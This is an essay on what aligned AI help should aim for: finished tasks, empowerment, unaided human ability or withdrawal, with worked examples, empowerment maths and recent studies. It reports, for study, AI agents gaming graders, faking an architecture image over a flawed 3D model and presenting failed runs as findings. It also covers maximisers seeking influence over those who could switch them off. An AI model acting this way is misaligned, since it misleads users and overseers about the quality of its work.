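# Should aligned AI aim to make people more capable and then withdraw? Empowerment, unaided ability and finished tasks as measures of success

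## Four standards of success for a system that helps people

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. It has focused mostly on preventing harm, for instance by training systems to refuse dangerous requests and by keeping them under human control. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call this "negative alignment" and argue that it sets a minimum standard without describing what good help is. A system can pass every safety test and still help badly. It may finish people's work but leave them unable to do it themselves, or it may spend so long teaching them that the work is finished too late to be useful.

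People face the same problem with human helpers, and usually solve it from context. A family hires an accountant to file its taxes and a piano teacher to teach its child to play. It would be annoyed if the accountant insisted on giving lessons in tax law, or if the teacher played the child's recital. Context is a much weaker guide with a general-purpose AI system, because the same system can file the taxes and teach tax law, so somebody has to decide what counts as success. One answer is that the system should make people more capable and then withdraw. That answer has several rivals, and it combines ideas that are easier to assess separately.

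### Objectives, success conditions and stopping conditions

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase. A success condition is the state in which the system counts as having done its job, whether or not anyone trained it to reach that state. A stopping condition is the state in which the system stops acting.

For a language-learning app, the objective, the success condition and the stopping condition can be very different. The developer may train the app to increase the minutes that users practise each day, which is its objective. A learner's success condition is being able to hold a conversation in Lisbon. The app stops when her subscription lapses, which may happen years after she becomes fluent or long before she can manage a simple exchange.

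An objective usually has no upper limit, since more minutes of practice are always possible, whereas the app either meets a success condition or doesn't. So someone can think that growth in human ability is the right way to judge an AI system without thinking that developers should train the system on a measure of that growth. Training on a measure encourages ways of raising it that don't improve ability, such as making the tests easier. Judging a system by growth in ability also doesn't settle when the system should stop.

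Some success conditions affect when a helper should stop. A plaster cast has done its job when the bone has healed, and it should then come off. A hearing aid does its job for as long as someone wears it, so continued use doesn't count against it. The cast has a self-limiting success condition, which is one that, once met, calls for the helper to reduce or end its own role. Withdrawal means that an AI system does this lastingly and of its own accord, rather than being switched off by other people. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI help is more like the cast or the hearing aid, and the answer may differ from one kind of help to another.

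### The four standards

The completion standard is the simplest. It is met when the result a person asked for exists, whoever did the work. A task-completion objective rewards this. Companies that sell AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) and their customers ordinarily use this standard. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, accordingly suggests that researchers track how complex the delegated tasks are, how long the agents run and how much they produce.

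Assisted ability is what a person can reliably bring about while the system is available. Under this standard, the system succeeds if people can bring about more with it than they could before. The measure is the range of results within a person's reach, even though the person may want only one of them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, have built assistants on this idea, which they call empowerment. In its general sense, empowerment is how much a person can bring about. A system that does well on assisted ability often does well on completion too, but not always. For example, an assistant that always correctly guesses the one thing its user usually wants, and can do nothing else, completes every usual request but can't help when the user wants something different.

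Unaided ability is what a person can reliably do without the system. By this standard, the system succeeds if people can do more without it than they could before it came. Laukkonen and colleagues come close to this standard when they propose measuring success by whether an agent helps a user complete a task while building the skills to perform it independently later, or to "monitor and control it at an expert level". The second option loosens the standard considerably, because a person who can supervise a machine expertly but cannot do its work still needs the machine.

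Skill is only part of unaided ability. A system might design a better sluice gate, leave clear instructions and then withdraw. The people who use the gate can then do more without the system, though none of them has learned much. A measure of unaided ability should therefore include the tools, records and working rules that remain after the system withdraws.

The withdrawal standard, the most demanding of the four, requires that people no longer need the system and that it then leaves. A system that leaves while people still need it has abandoned them, and if it stays after they stop needing it, it meets only the standard of unaided ability. A few writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, endorse the withdrawal standard and propose that an aligned system should work to make itself unnecessary.

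### An invented example: the water board

A hypothetical regional water board runs a dam, two town reservoirs and a set of sluice gates. At the start of each season, its members choose what they want the water to do. Today they can reliably secure any one of four outcomes: full reservoirs for the towns by summer, irrigation for the valley farms, a strong river for spawning fish, or enough empty space behind the dam to catch a flood. "Reliably" means that they get whichever outcome they choose.

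System A forecasts the rain, sets the gates and adjusts them through the night. While it runs, the board can secure any one of 16 outcomes, many of them combinations too delicate for its own engineers to manage. Over the year the engineers stop practising, two of them take other jobs, and the old gate tables go out of date. If the board loses the system after that year, it can secure only 2 outcomes.

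System B works more slowly and teaches. It explains its forecasts, has the engineers set the gates, and points out their mistakes before those mistakes affect the water. While it runs, the board can secure any one of 8 outcomes, all of which are among the 16 available with System A. If the board loses System B after a year, it can still secure any one of those 8.

| Standard | What it measures at the board | System A | System B |
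|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Requests met while the system runs | Any of 16, quickly | Any of 8, more slowly |
| Assisted ability | Outcomes within reach with the system | 16 | 8 |
| Unaided ability | Outcomes within reach after a year, without the system (4 at the start) | 2 | 8 |
| Withdrawal | Outcomes the board loses if the system leaves | 14 | 0 |

System A is better by the standards of completion and assisted ability, and System B is better by those of unaided ability and withdrawal. Two board members could therefore agree on every number in the table and still vote for different systems.

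The board could withdraw System B without loss, but the withdrawal standard is met only if it does so. If the board kept running the system out of habit for another ten years, the counts would stay the same and the standard would still not be met.

Under System A the board is dependent, meaning that the gap between its assisted and unaided ability would hurt people if the system disappeared. Loss of skill is one cause of dependence, but there are others. Suppose the engineers had kept up their practice, so that without System A the board would drop by 12 outcomes, back to the 4 it started with. Farmers in the valley might still have planted thirsty crops, counting on water that only System A could deliver, and those crops would fail.

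If the board weighed the risk of losing the system by averaging the counts over future seasons, System A would come out ahead unless the board expected to spend more than four seasons in seven without the system. (If a share *p* of seasons is spent without the system, System A averages 16 − 14*p* outcomes and System B averages 8, so the two are equal when *p* is 4/7.) Few boards would expect to do without a working system more than half the time, so this average favours System A, but it is a crude measure. It gives a missing option the same weight in a mild spring as in the worst drought for fifty years, and a system may well fail when its absence does the most harm. It also assumes that the engineers never relearn what they lost, which underrates System A.

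Counting outcomes also has limits. It treats every outcome as equally worth having, and it leaves out everyone except the board, including people downstream whose river runs low whenever the valley farms do well.

### Telling assisted from unaided ability in practice

In real cases, investigators can separate the two abilities only by testing people both with and without the system. A 2026 trial with patent lawyers did this. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, the economist David Autor of MIT and six Google researchers followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and gave some of them an AI drafting assistant. Independent attorneys who did not know which lawyers had the assistant scored the work. Access to the assistant raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and by 0.38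 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would move a draft from the median to about the 65th percentile.

The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. The gains were concentrated among those with at least seven years' experience, and junior lawyers showed no gain on average. Anyone who looked only at the drafts would have reported a success and missed this difference.

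*La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, an account of the same trial in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, adds a figure for time saved, which is closer to the completion standard. In the first assessment, the lawyers reported saving about ten minutes on a task that otherwise took 112, but by day 90 the saving was no longer statistically conclusive. The tool therefore looks modest on speed, better on the quality of assisted work, and mixed on what the lawyers could do alone. The trial is weak evidence for more general claims because only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the full protocol and Google paid for it.

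Asking people whether they are learning is easier than testing them, but it gives much weaker evidence. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users of its AI system, Claude, to records of how they used it. About 68% said that they learn more with AI, and people who handed over whole tasks said so about as often as people who worked alongside the system. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic notes that people's skills can erode while they report learning more, so the survey cannot rule out a decline. System A's engineers, for example, might have reported learning a great deal in their year because they had learned how System A behaves.

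### How much work people now hand over

The choice of standard would matter less if people only consulted AI systems and did the work themselves. Many still work that way or use no AI at all. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that 55% of American workers do not use AI regularly for their jobs, though their sample came from an opt-in online panel. But delegating work to AI is already common. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

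The change has been fast among the heaviest users. Johnston and colleagues used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced human would need for each request made by people using Codex on personal accounts. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work. By May 2026, 25.6% did. These users are a small, keen minority, since fewer than 1% of the people active on OpenAI's personal plans used Codex.

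Anthropic has gone further than almost any other employer in handing work to AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, counting only the agents that staff use interactively. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Such an organisation can easily measure its finished work, but to find out what its staff could still do without the agents, it would have to take the agents away for a while, which becomes more disruptive with every task it hands over. Handing over work in this way across a whole economy is one route to what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in work, decisions and culture, without any takeover.

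## The case for judging AI by finished tasks

Most people who give work to an AI system want the work done, and the completion standard judges the system by whether it does it. Writers on AI safety defended a version of this standard years before AI agents went on sale, although it may look like the least thoughtful of the four because it is close to what companies already measure. They thought that a system with a limited job would be safer than one with an open-ended mission, even a kind mission such as helping people flourish.

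### A limited job has an end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the idea in *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A task-directed AGI carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can fulfil with limited effort. The alternative is a system that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "sovereign".

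An open-ended goal gives a system reasons to behave badly even when the goal sounds harmless. A system built to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more factories, money and electricity, and more influence over anyone who might switch it off. A system with one limited job has far less use for these things. It can also be less powerful, and it can ask its users questions before and during the job. Its designers have an easier problem too, because specifying "cure cancer" and every side effect to avoid, though hard, is easier than specifying everything that humans value. Arbital still describes the gain as only a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

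Part of the difficulty is that a job with an obvious end can still keep a machine working forever. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. The goal has limits in space and time, and no score can beat 1. But if the broomstick maximises its expected score, it never has a reason to stop. Its cameras might be faulty, so the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, and another bucket might raise it from 0.9990 to 0.9991. There is then an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

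E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

where E[U | π] is the expected score under plan π. A maximiser always prefers the next plan in the series, and the workshop floods.

A "satisficer" accepts any plan that is good enough, for example any plan with E[U | π] ≥ 0.95. It can choose one, carry it out and stop. This avoids endless effort, but the satisficer might choose a plan that fills the cauldron by flooding the workshop. It might also do damage after 1 p.m., because the goal ignores what happens then. Every part of the machine needs its own limit too, because a single subprocess that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible" would bring the open-ended goal back. Yudkowsky (2016) listed problems of this kind as unsolved research questions in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. A bounded task therefore makes a natural end possible, but designers still have to build a machine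 that stops there.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) applied similar thinking to AI as a whole. Studies of superintelligence had typically imagined one mind pursuing its own goals, which Drexler replaced with a large collection of services in a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes each service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. One service might design a bridge, a second might check the design and a third might order the steel. Each could be superhuman at its own task without needing any plan for the world. AI development has since gone somewhat differently, as one general-purpose model can now do work that Drexler's model divides among many specialised services. A company can still run that general-purpose model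 as many separate jobs, each with its own budget and deadline, and keep much of the safety benefit if the jobs really are separate.

Limiting an AI's job to finishing today's request also removes one motive for manipulating users, because the system gets no extra reward if they come back tomorrow. The language app, by contrast, is trained to increase minutes of practice, so it gets more reward when people find it hard to stop.

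### Results can be checked

Finished results have a practical advantage over human growth, which is that a computer can often mark them. Much of the recent progress in AI rests on this. Developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a common version works like this:

1. Developers collect problems with answers that a program can mark, such as sums with known solutions or coding jobs that come with tests.
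2. The model attempts each problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
3. The marking program gives each attempt a score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average attempts less likely.
5. The adjusted model tries new problems, and the cycle repeats.

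If two of eight attempts pass, for instance, the average score is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the average and each fail is 0.25 below it, so each pass affects the model three times as strongly as each fail. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time.

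The marking program can check a solution without being able to find one. A model can therefore become better than the people who train it, which is difficult if it learns only by imitating them. Flattery can also raise a model's score when people rate its answers, but it can't help a broken program pass its tests.

Today's systems seem strongest on tasks that are easy to check. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis of what makes tasks hard for AI, cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, offers a similar explanation for its own results, though it adds that companies may simply have trained their models on similar tasks.

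Nobody has an equally good marking program for human growth. A coding test runs in seconds, but a developer who wants to score a tutor on what its pupil can do alone a year later must wait a year. This is a strong reason to train AI on finished tasks but a weaker reason to judge it by them, because evaluators can wait much longer for an answer than developers can during training.

### People asked for the result

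Judging AI by finished tasks also respects people's choices about how to spend their time. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, describes telling Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The instruction ended "you do all the rest", so teaching him market research would have been a poor response. The model screened 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter for equipment sales reps about public works projects that had not yet gone out to bid. It read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues.

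Learning to do a task often takes more time than it later saves. Suppose it takes ten hours to learn how to declare a foreign inheritance, and knowing how saves two hours each time the form comes up and no help is available. The learner recovers the ten hours only after five such occasions, and most families never have more than one. A helper that turned every request into a lesson would also overrule people about which skills are worth having, and many would resent that more than the lost time.

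This argument is strongest when someone has thought about what they want and said it clearly. It is weaker when a student asks only for a finished essay at midnight, but wants both to get a good mark tomorrow and to be able to write by the summer.

### Some results are out of reach of teaching

For some results, teaching people is not an alternative to having AI do the work. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, went unproved for 167 years. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Both versions are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community certified the proof as correct the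 day after its release.

If Claude had spent those weeks making Alpöge a better mathematician, there would probably still be no proof. Humans might eventually have found one, but universities had been training brilliant people for well over a century without success. The same reasoning is more urgent in medicine, where a patient with six months to live needs a drug that works, even if her doctors could never have invented it. The theorem also stays useful whether or not Claude is available, like the sluice gate that a departing system leaves behind.

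The proof suits the completion standard unusually well, though. The statement of the hypothesis is short, so experts can confirm that the Lean version means what it should, and a computer can then check the proof. Very little other work can be checked this way. Even here, people seem to have wanted more than the finished result. The long version had already settled that the hypothesis is true, so it was probably cut by 99.6% because people hope to understand it. Alpöge also did part of the work, and a skilled person was still useful for most of the way, even though no one had solved the problem before. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

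### Working out what the person wants

The case of the student at midnight is a problem for any system that reads requests literally. Under a more refined version of the completion standard, the system should serve what the person wants and treat the request as evidence of it. Researchers call this goal inference. The system works out from a person's behaviour what they want, then acts to bring it about.

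Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described a game, now usually called an assistance game, with two players, a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does, and on a quantity θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it whenever the human acts, using Bayes' rule:

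P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

In words, an action counts as evidence for a goal to the extent that someone with that goal would be likely to take it.

Suppose the water board's system starts the season with a 60% probability that the board wants full reservoirs and a 40% probability that it wants empty space for a flood. The engineers then lower the water behind the dam by hand. They would do this one time in ten if they wanted full reservoirs, perhaps to inspect a wall, and eight times in ten if they wanted space for a flood. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for full reservoirs and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for flood space, so the probability that the board wants flood space rises to 0.32 / (0.06 + 0.32), or about 84%.

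The system could now act on its best guess, which would be right 84% of the time, or it could ask. If success is worth 1 and the bother of a question subtracts 0.05, asking is worth 0.95, so the system should ask whenever its best guess is less than 95% likely to be right. Its uncertainty about the goal is enough reason to consult people, so the designers don't need a separate rule telling it to.

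The human also has a reason to help the robot learn. In simulations of a simple navigation problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared people who did what was best for themselves with people who chose their actions to be informative. The robot served the second group better. Here the person teaches the system, the reverse of System B's lessons.

In principle, an assistance game has no bias towards finished work. If the student wants to become a better writer, that wish is part of θ, and a robot that learns of it should hold back from writing the essay. In practice, designers decide which values of θ the robot can consider and how it should interpret behaviour. If every candidate goal is a finished product, no evidence will lead the robot to conclude that the student wants to practise. A student who hands over an essay because of a deadline also looks to the robot just like one who never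 wants to write again.

Help can also change the evidence about what people want. After a year with System A, the board's engineers would hand over the gates every time, because they could no longer set them well. A system that took this for a preference would become more and more confident that they wanted to hand over control, even though its own help had caused the behaviour. Designers could model this effect, but the system would then need to estimate what the engineers could do without it, which the completion standard does not require.

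### The task ends, but the person comes back

Finishing a task ends the work on that task but doesn't change the system's role. System A's job for the board ends with the season, and a new one starts with the next. After ten years it would have finished every job it was given without ever leaving the gates. If each task takes at most *e* hours of effort and people bring *n* tasks, the total is up to *n* × *e* hours, and the completion standard limits only *e*. The same is true of Drexler's model, on a much larger scale. The abstract of *Reframing Superintelligence* says AI will enable, among other things, an "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks", so people could end up doing very little even if every service stopped on time.

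A defender of the completion standard can accept all of this. A system with an unending role may be more like the hearing aid than the plaster cast, and the safety argument for bounded tasks was about systems running out of control, not about people relying on them too much. That seems right, but then the fact that a task ends can't reassure anyone worried about dependence.

Somebody also has to choose the next task. In a discussion on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a task-directed system needs a person to make every medium-term and long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The problem would be worse if people needed AI advice to make those decisions, because the AI advisers would need instructions too. Christiano preferred a system that predicts what instruction a person would give, acts on it, and only occasionally checks with the person.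 Yudkowsky replied that predicting human judgement this well is probably much harder than building a cautious system that makes a burrito when someone asks for one.

They disagreed about which design was safer, but their exchange also shows that the design affects whether work has a natural stopping point. If people choose every task, the system stops after each one, but people become a bottleneck. Anthropic's staff are already close to this, since their agents write more than they can comfortably read. If the system predicts the next instruction and carries on, each task still nominally ends, but the system can keep starting new ones indefinitely. Goal inference helps the completion standard reflect what people want, but it also makes it easier to leave people out.

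### Who can tell that the work is finished

The completion standard needs somebody to decide whether the result is good enough. This is easy for a proof in Lean but not for most paid work, and measured performance depends heavily on who does the marking. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators in mid-2026 judged that the best model, Fable 5, matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of projects, and that GPT-5.5 did so on 6.3%. When the index began, the best agent's figure was 2.5%.

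The researchers also tried AI judges, which would have been much cheaper. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building when its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it. The AI judges ranked the systems correctly, so they could help a customer choose between products. But a developer who trained a system on their scores would reward work that clients would refuse.

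Something like this may already be happening. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one commentator's impression, but the step-by-step account of training gives a reason to expect it, because training strengthens any behavior that earns a pass, including tricks.

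Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks and marked the results by hand, providing some of the best evidence on the gap between high scores and usable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the real tasks Fable met 82% of the standard on average and Astra 65%. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is another reason for caution about AI judges.

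Work that scores 65% or 82% still needs a person to find and fix its mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the same tests, reports that each piece of work at that level would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader without experience of such experiments might well have believed it.

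All of this is consistent with the completion standard, because by that standard these tasks are unfinished. The models are also improving quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. But as models improve, their remaining mistakes get harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that, on another set of office tasks, weaker models produced unusable files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that someone could find only by comparing several sources.

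Finding such mistakes takes people who know the work. The water board can easily see whether its reservoirs are full, but it needs good engineers to tell whether System A has strained the dam to fill them. Under the completion standard, System A gets no credit for keeping those engineers in practice. If their skills fade while the system does the work, the board can still count finished tasks but will be less able to tell whether they were done well.

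## The case for empowerment: widening what people can bring about

A system that doesn't know what someone wants can still help by making more outcomes possible and letting them choose. For example, a water board with better gates can fill its reservoirs one season and make room for floodwater the next, and nobody has to predict which it will want. Empowerment is based on this idea and aims to increase assisted ability.

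The main argument for empowerment is that it is hard to work out what people want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that controls several doors. If the robot guesses that a woman is heading for door B when she wants door C, it opens the wrong one. If it opens both, it helps her without knowing where she is going. It can leave door A shut because it is too small for her, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

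People's wants also change, and people don't always know what they want or act on it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) compares a good assistant to a good parent, who prepares a child to make decisions without deciding in advance how the child should live.

Users' approval can be a poor guide to whether an assistant has helped them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that risked distorting users' view of reality, or leading them into judgements and actions at odds with their own values. The riskier conversations received higher approval ratings. Training a system on approval might therefore make such conversations more common. An empowerment objective needs neither a rating nor a guess about the user's goal, but it does need a way to measure how much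 a person can bring about.

### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed the measure that most later work uses. They wanted to know how animals and robots might choose what to do when they have no particular task. Chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and good Othello players seek positions that leave them many moves. In each case, success means being able to do more things later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, add that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

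The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. A telegraph line carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, perhaps with errors, and its channel capacity is the most information it can carry. Klyubin and colleagues treated a person's actions as the signal and what the person later perceives of the world as the message received. An action made a difference if an observer who saw only the result could tell which action the person had taken.

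Information theorists measure uncertainty with a quantity called entropy, written H, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The information that an action A carries about a later state S is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the largest value this can take:

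E = max I(A; S), over all ways of choosing among the actions

Because of the maximum, the measure depends on what a person could do, whatever they in fact do.

Suppose someone has four actions, each of which always leads to a different outcome. If they use all four equally often, the outcome has 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the action is known, 0 bits remain, so empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. In general, someone who can reliably bring about *n* different outcomes has log₂ *n* bits of empowerment. A hundred actions that all lead to the same outcome give 0 bits.

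Unreliable actions give much less empowerment. Suppose someone has two buttons, and each produces the other button's outcome 10% of the time. The outcome starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and about 0.47 bits remain once the button is known, so empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked. If a misfire visibly did nothing instead, empowerment would be 0.9 bits, because an observer could recognise every failure and trust every other result.

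The four outcomes the water board can bring about today amount to 2 bits of empowerment. System A, which does the work for the board, raises this to 4 bits while it runs but leaves only 1 bit if the board loses it after a year. System B, which teaches the engineers, gives 3 bits whether or not the board loses it. A board that maximised its empowerment while the system was running would choose System A.

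Measuring outcomes in bits instead of plain counts weakens System A's position. If the board spends a share *p* of its seasons without the system, System A averages 4 − 3*p* bits and System B averages 3, so System A loses its lead once *p* reaches one third. With plain counts, it kept its lead until *p* reached four sevenths. The logarithm gives a fall from 4 outcomes to 2 the same weight as a fall from 16 to 8, so it penalises a system more heavily than plain counts do for leaving people with very few options. That seems sensible for a board that has to cope with floods, but the mathematics doesn't prove that bits are the right unit for what people care about.

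The result also depends on how far ahead we look and what the person can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues simulated a creature that moves one square at a time on an open grid. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 squares, so at five steps it has 61 possible positions, or 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby lowers this slightly by blocking some paths. A box that the creature can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the creature also controls where the box ends up. Pushing the box adds nothing if the creature can't perceive it.

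### A substitute for the three laws of robotics

An agent that maximises its own empowerment tries to keep its options open, which is a worrying trait in a powerful machine. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should also maximise the empowerment of the people around them. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots that must protect humans from harm, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Such laws require a robot to understand words like "harm", whose meaning lawyers still dispute. Salge and Polani replaced the words with three channel capacities:

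- Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to what the person later perceives. It stands in for protection from harm, because an injured or trapped person can do less.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to what the robot perceives. It stands in for obedience, because it is high when the robot stays within the person's influence and responds predictably.
- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to what the robot perceives. It stands in for self-preservation, because a broken robot can do nothing.

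In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's way but couldn't harm the robot. Human empowerment was highest when the robot blocked the beam so that the person could pass, though nobody had programmed a rule about lasers. When the person was far away, the robot had no reason to block the beam, because the beam didn't affect where the person could go within the next few steps.

The robot's own empowerment caused more awkward behaviour. In another simulation, the robot switched off whenever it came too close to a person. Its empowerment fell to zero there, which gave it a reason to keep its distance. Other researchers had found that a computer-controlled companion in a game similarly avoided standing in front of the player in case the player shot it. They reduced the problem by having the companion assume that the player was friendly.

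Salge and Polani also combined the three kinds of empowerment in a weighted sum, so a large enough gain for the robot can outweigh a loss for the person. Asimov ranked his laws so that a robot could never trade a person's safety for its own. Salge and Polani don't offer their proposal as a complete ethics for robots, and they treat all three quantities as secondary to the robot's main job. The assistants later researchers built try to increase only the human's empowerment.

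### A copilot that can't see the landing site

Researchers can calculate empowerment exactly only in small, simple worlds. A creature with five possible moves has 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten moves, and in a noisy world the calculation needs the probability of every possible result of each sequence. Training an assistant alongside a real person requires a much faster method.

Du and colleagues first tested the idea in a grid world small enough for an exact method to be practical. Four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted to reach. In all 100 trials with random goals, an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded, and the person took 4.8 steps on average.

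An assistant that inferred goals did better when it had only two candidates to choose between and one was correct. It also always succeeded, and the person took only 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 50% when it had to consider every square, and was 55% when the true goal was missing from its short list. It failed because it sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and neither of them moved again. Empowerment is therefore a good fallback when a system might be wrong about someone's goal, though it is slower than acting on the goal directly when the system has the right one.

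For work with real people, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a rough stand-in. At each moment, the software simulates several random sequences of actions and measures how widely the final states are spread. It gives the assistant a bonus when the spread is large:

reward = ordinary reward + *c* × spread of final states

where *c* sets how much the bonus matters. The spread is quick to compute, but it is a crude measure of control. If half the simulations end at position 0 and half at position 10, the variance is 25. If they end evenly at all eleven whole-number positions from 0 to 10, the variance is only 10, though the second case offers far more outcomes. Gusts of wind would also increase the spread while reducing anyone's control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

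Their study used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. Both copilots could change the player's commands. Each received the player's last 20 commands but not the location of the flags. Training rewarded both copilots for successful landings, and one also received the bonus for spread.

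Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 versus 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher too, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

The players' comments suggest that the copilot helped by taking some control away. It slowed and steadied the lander but left them with less control over the side thrusters. Most players did better this way, so a person can become more able to reach a goal while having less say over each movement.

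Too large a bonus made the copilot override the player and hover, because landing would have used up the lander's options. Salge and colleagues had warned in 2013 that a system that maximises empowerment won't seek a state that offers few further options, even if somebody wants it. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the bonus small and also rewarding landings, so their result supports empowerment as an addition to an ordinary objective. Their study doesn't show whether either copilot made anyone a better pilot, because it compared two kinds of help and the players practised before flying with the copilots.

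### Counting what people actually do

Channel capacity includes options that a person would never use. Myers and colleagues replaced it with effective empowerment, which measures the same kind of information but for how the person actually behaves. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the original quantity "potential empowerment" and points out that researchers don't always distinguish the two. For example, a family of methods for learning skills maximises only effective empowerment.

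Potential and effective empowerment can differ greatly. The board's potential empowerment today is 2 bits. If it chose full reservoirs in 85% of seasons and each of the other three outcomes in 5%, its effective empowerment would be about 0.85 bits. If it chose full reservoirs every year, the figure would be zero, even though it always got what it wanted. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, because researchers only need to observe people's behavior, but people with steady habits score low. An assistant could raise their scores by drawing them into situations where they act less predictably, whether or not they benefit.

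Myers and colleagues estimate it by a method called contrastive learning:

1. The software records what the person and the assistant do, and what happens afterwards.
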